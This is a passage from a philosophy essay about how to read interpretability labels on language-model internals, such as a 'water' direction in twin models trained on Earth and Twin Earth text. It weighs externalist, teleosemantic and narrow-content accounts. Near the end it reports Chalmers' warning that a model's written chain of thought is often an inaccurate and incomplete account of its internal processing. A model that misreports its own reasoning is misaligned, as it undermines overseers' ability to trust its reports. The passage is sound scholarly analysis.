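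Mandelkern and Linzen treat text as part of a Kripkean chain. People can refer to things they know little about or have false beliefs about, as long as they belong to a community whose words have the right history. If language models can belong to such a community, their words could refer in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), make a similar point about internal states. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes a model's activations, so a causal chain runs from the cats to the activations. They add that causal theories have to allow for indirect connections anyway. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm does not cause the reading. Falling air pressure causes both.

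Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as others did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner survey several replies. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, since developers build models to continue the patterns of earlier usage. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition is enough. Lederman and Mahowald compare models to a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from the human text behind them. They note, as a difficulty for this view, that models seem able to introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters, and no chain in the training text leads to those names.

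The difficulty about new names does not affect "water", which has been in use for centuries. These accounts mostly concern words, which is a more serious limitation here. A direction in activation space has never appeared in anyone's text, so it cannot simply inherit a reference the way a word might. It needs some connection with the word, and we can find out which direction has that connection only by examining the model.

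### How much work internal states do

Cappelen and Dever conclude in *Making AI Intelligible* that content "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational structure" of a system and can only be found in external factors. Earlier in the book, however, they qualify externalism about people, saying that a person's internal state "may do some of the work in fixing content" and that connections with the environment and society also help fix it.

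If this is also true of machines, part of their conclusion still holds. Twin models have the same internal structure, so that structure cannot by itself determine which liquid they refer to. But it does not follow that a researcher could find a direction's content without looking inside the model. A sparse autoencoder can find tens of thousands of features in one model, and they all share that model's training history, so the history can't explain why one feature would be about water and another about wine. The difference has to come from the features themselves, for instance from which tokens activate them and which tokens they promote.

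The comparison with money allows for this. A banknote gets its value from social practices, but a cashier who knows all about those practices still has to look at the note to tell a twenty from a fifty. The problem is hard to see in the SmartCredit example because the programmers labelled the output whose meaning is in question. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that explaining the content of internal states that never appear as output would be a further task, and interpretability researchers mostly study these states.

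One of their own examples also suggests that internal changes matter. A network learns to detect cancer from labelled cases, then keeps adjusting its categories until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It might have corrected the doctors' mistakes, discovered a medically better category than cancer, or drifted into a useless one. The labelling history is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart a researcher has to find out how the network now sorts new cases. The qualification therefore doesn't affect the claim about H₂O and XYZ, but it undermines the stronger claim that looking inside is the wrong approach altogether.

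### Alien contents and the case for AI minds

Since publishing that book in 2021, Cappelen and Dever have questioned whether machines' contents must resemble ours. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, they imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and crime reports to find out why people in a community are dying younger. The system might identify a cause that no human language has a word for. A model that writes fluent English might also be using English words to express contents of its own.

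A machine's states could also get their content from unfamiliar sources. Much of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They raise the possibility that the way the archive extracts and stores text helps determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". But they don't think that just any fact could play such a role. Nobody should accept, for example, that the positions of the quartz crystals in a pet rock make it say that it's snowing.

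In the same paper, Cappelen and Dever argue that externalism is true of human languages only because of how people happen to use them. Speakers let experts correct them, and they treat a name as referring to the person at the origin of its use. Cappelen and Dever add that an internalist theory would fit a language whose speakers did neither. This affects the argument about twin models because Putnam's verdict on Oscar's word "water" depends on Oscar's community caring what the liquid really is. For the verdict to carry over to a language model, the model must either share that practice or inherit its results, and the causal chain alone does not guarantee this.

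Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the much bolder thesis that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so anyone justified in saying that ChatGPT answers questions is also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to it. The argument does not rely on interpretability, and one section of the book argues that mechanistic interpretability can't help us discover language models' mental states. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses the thesis critically but accepts that traditional philosophical views contain anthropomorphic assumptions.

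Everyday observation alone does not settle the Twin Earth question. Observers on both planets would report that the model had answered a question "about water", but "water" in each report would refer to whatever the word refers to in the observer's own language. The same is true of the words used to label features.

### Function and the possibility of error

Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs whenever a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has not misperceived anything. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain why correlation is not enough for representation. A representation can be wrong, so a theory of content has to provide a standard of correctness.

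Function-based theories, which philosophers call teleosemantic, get the standard from what a state is supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why hearts evolved. Likewise, the frog's state has the function of detecting flies if evolution preserved it because it detected flies. In that case, the state is in error when a bee triggers it. In an artificial system, training could take the place of evolution, and the designers' intentions might sometimes assign a function directly.

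Harding (2023) proposed criteria of this kind for language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) both discuss them. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, such as being plural:

1. the pattern must carry information about the property;
2. the model must use that information to perform its task;
3. it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

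Neither paper adopts the third condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats it as redundant for belief-like states. According to *Representation in large language models*, the mere fact that a system represents or misrepresents something does not explain its behaviour, so a test for representation need not mention misrepresentation.

Harding includes the condition because she thinks, as Nicholas Shea does, that representation should help explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. Much of this work draws on Shea's 2018 theory, which holds that a correspondence between internal states and the world contributes to content only if the system exploits it, so that its success at a task depends on the correspondence.

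Millière and Buckner show how to test the conditions with grammatical number. The first two need only the methods already described. A probe that distinguishes singular from plural subjects tests whether the activations carry this information, and erasing the information tests whether the model uses it.

To look for misrepresentation, a researcher needs a sentence that the model gets wrong. One candidate is the unfinished sentence "The key to the cabinets", which has a singular subject but ends with a plural noun. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.7 as the next word and "is" 0.2, and the probe gives a plural subject a probability of 0.9. If the researcher changes the activation until the probe's probability falls to 0.1, and the model then gives "is" 0.75 and "are" 0.15, she has some evidence that the activation misrepresented the subject as plural and that this caused the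 mistake.

But her conclusion assumes that the activation is supposed to match the subject's number. If its function were to track the number of the nearest noun, its plural value would have been correct, since "cabinets" is plural, and the fault would lie in how later layers used it. Millière and Buckner stress that probing and intervention do not supply this standard of correctness. It has to come from a theory of what the activation is for, and such theories typically appeal to a history of selection.

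Number is a property of the sentence, so it is the same on both planets. Suppose that an explorer from Earth lands on Twin Earth and writes, "I filled my cup from the lake." A researcher gives this sentence to both twin models, and the water direction becomes active in each. If the direction's function is to track H₂O, this activation is an error, because the lake contains XYZ. If its function is to track XYZ, or any watery liquid, the activation is correct. Changing the activation won't help her decide which function the direction has, since both models will then produce the same text about thirst, boats or ice.

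### Whether function can separate H₂O from XYZ

In the frog's case, selection can favour flies over bees because frogs can eat flies but may be stung by bees. But the difference between H₂O and XYZ never affected either model's training. Each update to the weights was the same in both models, and would have been the same if Earth's rivers had always contained XYZ, as long as people had written the same text.

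One response is that a description of a state's function should include only the properties that explain why the state was selected. People wrote what they did because the liquid was clear, drinkable and good for washing, and XYZ has these properties too. The function of the water direction would then be to track watery liquid in general. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander makes a similar argument about toads. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. Neander concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving objects, although the toads fed on flies.

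Someone might object that the actual liquid matters, not what would have happened with a different one. People on Earth wrote about H₂O, so the direction acquired the function of tracking H₂O. Causal theorists can support this with Goldstein and Levinstein's example of a photograph of one identical twin, which represents her and not her sister even though it resembles both perfectly. This seems right, but the causal connection determines whom the photograph shows. In the same way, the causal history of the text would determine that the direction represents H₂O, and the claim that training favoured the direction for its usefulness would add nothing to the explanation.

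Information does not single out one content either. On Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. An ideal water direction would be active only on text about the local watery liquid. On Earth, its activity would make it certain that the text is about H₂O, that it is about a watery liquid, and that it is about either H₂O or XYZ. If we think the model is equally likely to have come from Earth or Twin Earth, the probability that the text is about H₂O is only 1/2, while the other two probabilities are still 1.

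One can therefore accept a function-based theory and deny that twin models differ in content. Content is still wide on such a theory, because an exact copy of the model that came together by chance, with no training, would have no functions and so no content. But if the twins' training histories gave them the same functions, both represent watery liquid. Selection alone does not establish step 4 of the numbered argument, that one model refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ.

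### Whether training selects only for tracking text

Butlin (2021) raises a more basic worry. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. A state that helps with this may have the function of tracking something in the text, such as grammatical number, but it is hard to see how it could acquire the function of tracking a liquid. If it could not, a water direction would not represent H₂O, XYZ or watery liquid in general.

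Millière and Buckner describe a reply from Coelho Mollo and Millière (2025), who appeal to post-training, in which developers train a model further to make it useful in conversation. Developers often use people's ratings of the model's answers at this stage. If people prefer accurate answers, training will favour internal states that help the model give them, and an answer's accuracy depends on the world. A model could acquire world-directed functions in this way without a camera or a body, and adding a camera would not be enough without the right kind of training.

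If this reply is right, a direction's content depends on the model's stage of training. GPT-2 Small, which contains the water feature on Neuronpedia, was trained only to predict text. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, that feature could at best represent something about text, but the same direction might come to represent a liquid if developers trained the model further on people's ratings.

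Post-training may also help to give the twin models different content. A rater on Earth approves the answer "Water puts out most wood fires" because H₂O does, and her counterpart on Twin Earth approves the same answer because XYZ does. The ratings must match for the models to remain twins, but the answers have to meet different standards on the two planets because the raters' word "water" already refers to different liquids. Raters who cared only about watery liquid in general could have given exactly the same ratings. So a theory that relies on post-training also has to rely on whatever gives the raters' own words their reference. This would be circular as an explanation of all reference, but not as an account of machines.

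Goldstein and Levinstein reply differently to the worry about next-token prediction, arguing that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. Knowing some physics helps predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training could favour states that track physical facts even though nobody rewarded the model for tracking them. They also think the objection would count against human cognition, which involves a lot of pattern recognition and statistical learning too.

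Goldstein and Levinstein's main case study is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves usually changed to suit the new board. This is good evidence that training on sequences can produce states that track something the sequences don't explicitly describe, but weaker evidence that it can produce states that track physical things. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that Othello's rules are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. Since the lists of moves would be the same for a game on a wooden board and a game on a screen, nothing in the training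 would lead the model to track one rather than the other.

### Satisfying several theories at once

Philosophers disagree about which theory of representation is correct, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models satisfy the conditions of several theories at once. They argue that language models satisfy all five conditions they consider: the models' internal states carry information about the world, cause the models' behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

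They take their evidence about information from probes and their evidence about causes from interventions. For reasoning, they cite a study of how GPT-4 decides whether something counts as a mop. People's judgements depend more on an object's structure and how someone uses it than on what its maker intended, and GPT-4's judgements followed a similar pattern. They also cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which 9 o'clock plus five hours is 2 o'clock. It first memorised the training examples and later switched to a general method. For selection, they point out that training preserves whatever reduces prediction error, much as evolution preserves whatever improves survival. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes to a model's weights are not, since both processes make clear what counts as success.

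Some evidence points the other way. Models that have learned that A is B often fail to conclude that B is A, and Othello-GPT seems to rely partly on many separate rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a system can satisfy their conditions to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little. They think the case for language models is much stronger, although they are undecided about whether models have beliefs and desires.

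This strategy works well against someone who denies that language models represent anything, because it does not depend on a single controversial theory. It does less to show what a particular direction represents. Theorists could agree that the water direction is a representation but disagree about its content. A causal theorist might say it represents H₂O, a follower of Neander might say watery liquid, and someone persuaded by Butlin might say a topic in text. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that interesting questions remain about what in the world models represent.

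### What remains for interpretability to discover

If content comes from outside a model, interpretability researchers might seem to have nothing to discover about it. Cappelen and Dever come close to accepting this in *Making AI Intelligible*. They observe that people have always explained their own and others' decisions without knowing anything about the networks in their brains, and they call it tempting to conclude that knowledge of an AI system's network is likewise irrelevant to explaining its decisions.

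Their discussion of an imaginary stop-sign detector suggests a better answer. The detector is a network whose light blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Changes that people hardly notice, such as a few bits of coloured tape on the sign, can stop the light from blinking. The tape caused a mistake only if the network was detecting stop signs to begin with. It may instead have been responding to a complicated pattern that most of the stop signs in its training photographs shared. In that case, the tape removed the pattern and the network responded as it always does.

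Finding the pattern that actually makes the light blink requires studying the network, but calling the silent light an error also requires knowing, from the history of the labels, what the detector was supposed to respond to. Millière and Buckner similarly hold that once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness and a proposed content, researchers can test whether a language model's errors come from a particular activation having the wrong value.

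A researcher also can't tell from the origin of the training text which direction, if any, the model uses when it answers questions about water, or whether post-training strengthened that direction because it helped the model give accurate answers. To investigate this, she could compare the model before and after post-training and intervene on the direction in both versions. The results could support the claim that the direction has a world-directed function, but she would need records from outside the model to find out which liquid the writers and raters were talking about.

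## The view that interpretability reads narrow content and needs no more

People who hold the second view think a researcher can usually do without records of who wrote a model's training text. Exact duplicates share narrow content, so if that is what a label describes, tests that give the same result on both twin models have missed nothing. But it is hard to say what narrow content is. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and a researcher would extract something different from a model under each one.

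### Three ways to cope with externalism

Chalmers grants that externalism makes interpretation harder. He wants researchers to build systems for "thought logging", which would record an AI system's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change, in entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". Suppose the log includes a model's belief about what is in a kettle. An interpreter who has the relevant facts about the environment can write that the kettle contains water and mean H₂O by "water". This is consistent with Putnam's verdict, but those facts may be missing or hard to specify.

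An interpreter could instead record only narrow content, which is what twin models have in common. Chalmers believes that all mental states have narrow content as well as wide content, and that narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability. As a compromise, he suggests using environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere. The entry might then read "the kettle contains some of the clear liquid around here". He thinks such substitutions usually lose little explanatory power.

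Wide content can make a sensible thinker look irrational, which is one reason to prefer narrow content. In Kripke's example, a Frenchman named Pierre hears about a city called "Londres" and believes it is pretty. He later moves to London, finds it ugly, and never realises it is the same city. His beliefs contradict each other in their wide content, though he has made no mistake in reasoning. Something similar may happen in language models. Chalmers notes that a popular method for locating and editing facts in a model seems to find "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately. A log of wide contents could show such a model asserting and denying the same thing about cheese, but would not indicate that it had failed to connect the two words.

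According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gabriel Segal points to concepts of things that do not exist, such as phlogiston, which early chemists thought escaped from burning materials. No environment contains phlogiston, but the concept still helps to explain how people who had it reasoned. Segal suspects that concepts of real substances help to explain reasoning in the same way. A feature for phlogiston could likewise help to explain what a model writes about the history of chemistry. An externalist can answer that the word "phlogiston" has a history in chemists' writings even though the substance never existed.

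### A function from contexts to wide contents

Jerry Fodor, who once argued that psychology needs narrow content because a thinker's causal powers are intrinsic, proposed in 1987 that a narrow content is a function. Its input is a context, including the surroundings in which the thinker acquired the concept, and its output is a wide content. For the water direction in the twin models, the function would include these two values:

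text written by people who live with H₂O → H₂O

text written by people who live with XYZ → XYZ

To fill in the values, a researcher has to know how the origin of the text determines wide content, and theorists disagree about that. Someone with a causal theory would accept the two lines above, but a follower of Neander would enter "watery liquid" in both. So a researcher who turned to narrow content to avoid choosing between these theories would still have to choose.

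Fodor also noticed that nobody could say what a narrow content is, because English expressions have wide content and so none is synonymous with it. Such a function also isn't true or false by itself. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, Oscar₂'s thought "Lake Superior is full of water" would be true and Oscar₁'s would be false, although the two thoughts have the same narrow content. Fodor concluded that narrow content was only potential content, and he later gave up the notion.

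Robert Stalnaker's "diagonal proposition" repairs the second defect. For each context, we ask whether the thought would be true in that same context. Oscar's thought that a beaker contains water is true where he learned the word from XYZ and the beaker holds XYZ, and also true with H₂O in both roles. It is false where he learned the word from H₂O and the beaker holds sulphuric acid. The answers are the same for both Oscars, and together they place a condition on the world.

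### Conceptual role

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, imagines a teenager on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth, each of whom thinks "Michael Jackson struts". They are thinking about different people, but they share something that explains why they buy the same sorts of tickets and have the same fantasies. Given each teenager's context, it also determines whom she is thinking about. Block calls what they share narrow meaning and explains it in terms of conceptual role.

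The logical word "and" is the easiest example. Suppose a thinker has a mental symbol ∗. She tends to infer P∗Q from her beliefs P and Q, and to infer both P and Q from P∗Q. We can then reasonably interpret ∗ as "and", and perhaps this pattern is all it takes to mean "and". For "water" the pattern would be much larger and include links to thirst, rain and ice.

An interpreter would therefore have to extract a map of a model's inferences. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that a thought's role includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances as well as its actual effects. These are easier to test in models than in brains, because a researcher can change one activation and run the model again. But the map would be enormous, since the features that Korznikov and colleagues found in one small model form about 5.4 billion ordered pairs, and the effect of one feature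 on another may vary from text to text. The researcher would also have to separate inferences from other effects. The GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia makes "wine" more probable as the next token, but this hardly counts as an inference about wine.

Chalmers cites a 2022 paper by Piantadosi and Hill, *Meaning without reference in large language models*, as an application of this approach. If conceptual role is enough for meaning, the word "water" in a text-only model can have a meaning whether or not it refers to anything, and it has the same meaning in twin models.

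However, a map of the inferences a model actually makes is not obviously a map of meanings. If a model's dispositions define what "is" means to it, then its frequent failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B" is part of that meaning and cannot be a mistake. Conceptual role also does not directly specify when a thought is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block himself thought that conceptual role determines content, but left open whether it is a kind of content.

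### Notional worlds

Daniel Dennett proposes that the narrow content of an organism's states is the set of environments to which the whole organism is ideally suited, which he calls its notional world. This doesn't require the organism to answer questions, so it applies to cats and dogs as well as people. A language model that only predicts text is suited to worlds that supply the kind of text it was trained on, and Earth and Twin Earth suit the twin models equally well. A world without liquids would suit them just as well if a random process there happened to print the same strings. The notional world of such a model might therefore contain nothing definite except text.

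Dennett's method has trouble with people too. Someone who believes that a maniac is trying to kill her is still better suited to a world without the maniac. If we ask instead which worlds she is best prepared to cope with, we would have to credit a woman trained in martial arts with beliefs about attackers she doesn't expect to meet. The method also describes a system's view of the world as a whole, without dividing it among particular states, so an interpretability researcher could not use it to find the content of a single direction.

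### Primary intensions

Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, defines narrow content by what a thinker should conclude depending on how the world turns out. In 1750, Oscar₁ cannot tell by reasoning alone what the liquid in the lakes is made of. If he accepts that it is and always has been H₂O, he should conclude that water is H₂O, and likewise for XYZ. Both he and Oscar₂ can see that these conditionals are right without knowing any chemistry.

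A complete description of the universe would not be enough for these conclusions, because Putnam's universe contains both planets and Oscar has to know which one he is on. Chalmers therefore uses centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world *w* with a marked individual *i* and a marked time *t*. The primary intension of a concept is a function from centred worlds to extensions. For "water" it is roughly

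f(w, i, t) = the dominant clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes around *i* at *t* in *w*.

If *w* is Putnam's universe, then

f(w, Oscar₁, 1750) = H₂O

f(w, Oscar₂, 1750) = XYZ.

These are two values of one function, which both men share. Whole thoughts also have primary intensions, which give truth values instead of extensions. The table shows some values for either Oscar at three centred worlds.

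| | Earth: H₂O in the lakes and in the pool | Twin Earth: XYZ in the lakes and in the pool | Twin Earth: XYZ in the lakes, H₂O in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "water" picks out | H₂O | XYZ | XYZ |
| "There is water in my pool" | true | true | false |
| "Water is H₂O" | true | false | false |

Wide content, by contrast, is what a concept picks out in other possible worlds, given what the actual world is like. The lakes on Earth actually contain H₂O, and Kripke and Putnam say that XYZ would not have been water if it had filled them instead. On their view, Oscar₁'s concept picks out H₂O in every possible world, including worlds where the lakes hold XYZ. To find this wide content, we evaluate *f* at Oscar₁'s actual centre and use the result, H₂O, for all worlds. Oscar₂'s centre gives XYZ, so his wide content is different.

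On this account, a researcher who had extracted *f* from one twin model would have it for both. To learn what each model refers to, she would only need to find that model's actual centre. She would not have to settle the wide content first, as she would on Fodor's proposal.

Chalmers argues that primary intensions are narrow because duplicates who consider the same hypothesis about their surroundings should reach the same conclusions. Even a brain in a vat that has only ever received artificial stimulation would share Oscar's primary intensions if it were his duplicate. But if the hypothesis used the word "water" to describe what the lakes contain, the two Oscars would be considering different hypotheses. Chalmers therefore restricts the wording of hypotheses to terms that Twin Earth cases cannot affect, together with words like "I" and "now" that locate the centre.

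### The centre of a model that meets only text

For Oscar, the liquid "around here" is the one he drinks and swims in. A text-only model has no such surroundings. If its centre were the computer it runs on, the nearest clear liquid might be a coolant, which is unrelated to what the model has learned about water.

Chalmers's treatment of words that people use on the authority of others offers a better answer. When Putnam says "elm" without being able to recognise one, the primary intension of his concept picks out roughly whatever people around the centre call "elm". The corresponding function for a model *m* would be

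f(w, m, t) = whatever the writers of *m*'s training text called "water".

Its value is H₂O when the centre is the model from Earth and XYZ when the centre is its twin. The centre marks a model, and the training history connects that model to the right people. The framework allows such causal connections. For example, the primary intension of "Gödel" may require a causal link between the person it picks out and the thinker at the centre.

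But this function constrains what "water" refers to less than Oscar's does. If the writers had called a kind of sand "water", its value would be sand, even if their text described the sand as wet and drinkable. Oscar would presumably refuse to call sand "water" whatever other people said. A model that has learned thousands of facts about water might be more like Oscar, or its concept might combine the two functions. One could try to find out by telling the model that its writers used "water" for a powder. Its answer might be that water is a powder, or that the writers described it wrongly. We could not predict which from the direction's usual pattern of activity.

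Using a word deferentially also involves intending, at least tacitly, to use it as other people do, so it raises the same doubt about models as Kripke's account of names.

### Wide words in narrow descriptions

The content of "the clear liquid around here" may not be narrow either. Several philosophers have pointed out that "liquid" has Twin Earth cases too. On some planet, what people call liquids might be masses of very fine grains that look and flow like liquids. If "liquid" refers to a different kind of thing there, duplicates on the two planets use the phrase with different contents. Replacing "liquid" with a further description helps only if we eventually reach words that have no such cases.

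Chalmers replies that the phrase is only a rough guide to the function, which assigns values to particular centred worlds. This protects the theory, but someone who keeps a thought log still has to write the entries in words. His definition also requires describing centred worlds in neutral terms, and critics, including Laura Schroeter and Scott Soames, have questioned whether a suitable vocabulary exists.

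The compromise option does not require completely narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree, so that one content is narrower than another if we have to imagine a more remote possibility to find a duplicate who lacks it. By this measure "the clear liquid around here" is narrower than "water", because replacing H₂O with XYZ doesn't change it. A log written in such terms would be right about both twin models, and wrong only in more remote cases, such as a model from a planet where flowing sand takes the place of water.

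The phrase "around here" causes more trouble than "liquid". In the entry about the kettle, it would have to mean something like "around the people who wrote the training text". A reader who took it to mean the user's kitchen or the data centre would misunderstand the entry.

### Holism and Stalnaker's doubts

If every inferential connection counts towards a representation's conceptual role, changing one connection changes the content of almost every representation. Each update to a model's weights would then give the water direction a new content, and two models that differed at all would share no concepts. Aydede (1993) argues that a functional-role account of narrow content is either holistic in this way or unable to compare contents between individuals. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to say that a direction represents the same thing before and after post-training, though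 not for comparisons between twin models, which share all their connections.

A defender could count only some connections. Three inferences seem to be enough for "and", but there is no agreed list for "water". Chalmers's better reply is that primary intensions mostly stay the same when beliefs change. If Oscar learns that a lake has dried up, he revises his view about which centred world is actual, but not about what water would be in a given centred world. Two people with very different beliefs can also share a primary intension, as any two people do when each thinks "I am a philosopher".

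Stalnaker, who is generally sceptical of narrow content, doubts that we can identify a thought apart from its content and then ask what it would have meant on Twin Earth. With models we seem able to do this, because a researcher can identify a direction by its list of numbers. However, Stalnaker and Block (1999) showed that identifying thoughts this way makes diagonal propositions far too permissive. Imagine a planet with no watery liquid, where people use the string "water is wet" to mean that dogs have fur. If the same mental symbol or activation occurs there, the diagonal proposition is true at that planet because its dogs are furry. We could rule out this planet by requiring "water" to keep its wide content, but then "water is wet" would be false on Twin Earth. Requiring it to keep its narrow content instead would be circular.

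Chalmers answers that his definition doesn't need the thought to exist in the centred world. Oscar considers the planet of dogs as a hypothesis about his own surroundings and concludes that it has no water. But this reply applies only to thinkers who do not use the word deferentially. If a text-only model's concept picks out whatever its writers called "water", the writers' usage would determine what the model is talking about on the planet of dogs, so Block and Stalnaker's case is harder for such a model than for Oscar.

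### The argument from Mirror Man

The most sustained attack is the 2018 book *Narrow Content*, which Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020), in *Précis of narrow content*, summarise. They do not deny that narrow content exists. A rule that gave every thought the same content would make content narrow, since duplicates would trivially share it, but it would be useless. What they doubt is that any narrow content can do interesting theoretical work. Their central argument treats a content as something that gives a truth value when we apply it to an index, which is a list of circumstances such as a world, a thinker and a time. It goes as follows:

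1. If two thoughts match exactly in their internal qualities, including their relations to the rest of the thinker's inner life, they have the same narrow content.
2. A useful content should give a thought's actual truth value when we apply it to the index at which the thought occurs.
3. So two matching thoughts with different truth values must occur at different indices.
4. A world is not enough for an index. Two duplicates in identical offices each think "I am in room 250", and only one is right.
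5. A world and a thinker are not enough. Loop Lady's inner life repeats itself exactly, and a thought that is true in one cycle is false in another.
6. A world, a thinker and a time are not enough. The two halves of Mirror Man's brain are mirror images. In each half he thinks "That is human" at the same moment, but one thought is about a person on his left and the other is about a wax figure on his right.
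7. Including the thought itself in the index solves the problem, but then we could give all thoughts the same content and let the index explain every difference in truth value.

Primary intensions already use centred worlds, so steps 4 and 5 don't threaten them. Step 6 does, because both of Mirror Man's thoughts have the same centre. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne add that his thought on the left has logical connections to itself that it doesn't have to the thought on the right. Narrow content cannot explain this difference, although explaining the rational connections between thoughts was one of the main reasons for wanting it.

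Language models make cases like Mirror Man ordinary, even though Mirror Man itself sounds far-fetched. Suppose two people send the message "There is water in my glass" to the same model at the same moment, but one of the glasses contains gin. If the two runs produce identical activations, and those activations amount to a belief about the user's glass, then one belief is true and the other is false. Since the world, the model and the time are the same in both runs, a centre for a language model would also have to mark a particular conversation.

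According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers and Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, reply to the Mirror Man example by questioning whether mirror images really match in their internal qualities. Two runs of a model are not mirror images, so this reply does not help with the glasses. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that the two halves of Mirror Man's brain are in effect two thinkers. It is quite natural to suggest, similarly, that each conversation with a model has its own thinker. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne give further examples that they think neither reply can handle, and Jerzak himself calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists.

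Another reply is to assign content to a thinker as a whole rather than to individual thoughts, which Jerzak thinks suits a holistic view of the mind. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also prefers a different framework from the book's, but thinks the change strengthens the case against internalism. Interpretability researchers could not easily accept the holistic reply anyway, because they want to know what particular directions represent.

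Chalmers has also objected to the first step. He argues that internalists care whether content depends on anything outside the thinker, and need not say that it depends only on internal qualities. It might also depend on which particular thinker or thought is involved. Bourget and Mendelovici agree in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content"* that the dispute has always been about internal and environmental factors. Mirror Man's thoughts are two different internal items, so on this weaker notion they could differ in content. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call the notion "quasi-narrow" and suspect that it places no interesting constraint on content. Its drawback for interpretability is that exact duplicates no longer have to share their contents. Twin models could differ in quasi-narrow content even if every measurement gave the same result for both, and the second view was attractive because it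 ruled this out.

Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of the book's arguments are irrelevant because they don't separate indexical thoughts from others. Indexical thoughts involve words like "I" and "that", whose reference changes with context. The examples about the office and the wax figure both use such words. Whether the objection protects narrow content for "water" depends on how far Putnam's comparison of "water" with such words holds. The phrase "around here" makes that comparison explicit.

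Given these replies, narrow content works better for describing how a single system reasons than for assigning one item of content to each internal state. The argument shows that a researcher who chooses the narrow reading has to say what she would accept as the index, which for a language model would have to include the conversation. It does not show that the wide reading of a label is correct.

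### What present methods deliver

No method in use produces a primary intension. The closest would be to describe centred worlds to a model and ask what water is in each, which would give a few values of the function. But Chalmers defines the function by what an ideal reasoner should conclude, and a real model may reason badly. If the model was trained on recent text, that text probably also included discussions of Twin Earth, so the model might repeat what philosophers say. There is also no accepted way to derive the function from internal processes. Chalmers thinks it depends on the thinker's functional organisation together with conscious experience. If he is right about experience, a researcher might not be able to work out the function even from a complete record of a model's weights and activations.

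The methods are better at revealing conceptual role. Each intervention can reveal one connection, and a circuit brings several together. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, lists the active features but doesn't show how they combine. Features for Australia and for heat could both be active whether the model represents that Australia is hot or that it isn't.

Chalmers describes a method that comes nearer to a thought log. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe detected which name the model had tied to which country. Together, the probes could produce entries such as "LivesIn(Greg, Italy)". The method works only in small artificial worlds, for kinds of facts that the researchers chose in advance. It would produce the same entry for a twin model whose training text came from a planet with a different Italy. Someone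 who wants to read the entry narrowly would still have to say which function "Italy" stands for.

Many current models write out their reasoning in sentences, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Chalmers warns that this is often an inaccurate and incomplete account of what happens inside the model. Even an accurate account would use words like "water", and the reader would still have to choose between interpreting them as narrow or wide content.

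Interpretability research currently identifies vehicles, some of the causal connections between them, and strings of words that researchers or models attach to them. Chalmers expects that we could work out a system's beliefs and goals if we had a complete theory of how mental states get their content and knew all of the system's computations and any relevant facts about its environment. Nobody has such a theory yet, though he thinks interpretability work may help to develop one.

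## The view that content is a gloss researchers put on a computation

On the third view, interpretability researchers don't need a complete theory of how internal states get their content. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that scientists can explain a capacity such as sight by describing a computation, the mechanism that carries it out, and the environment in which it works. For Egan, saying that part of the mechanism "represents an edge" is a gloss that shows people how the computation accounts for the capacity they set out to explain. In a language model, "this direction represents water" would be the same kind of gloss.

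### Theory and gloss

*How to think about mental content* (Egan 2014) gives the example of a theory of how people reach for objects. According to the theory, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 3), the result is (3, 2), the movement the hand has to make. A sailor can use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure if she knows where her ship and the treasure are relative to her home port. A device that subtracts vectors would still subtract them if someone moved it from an arm to a ship.

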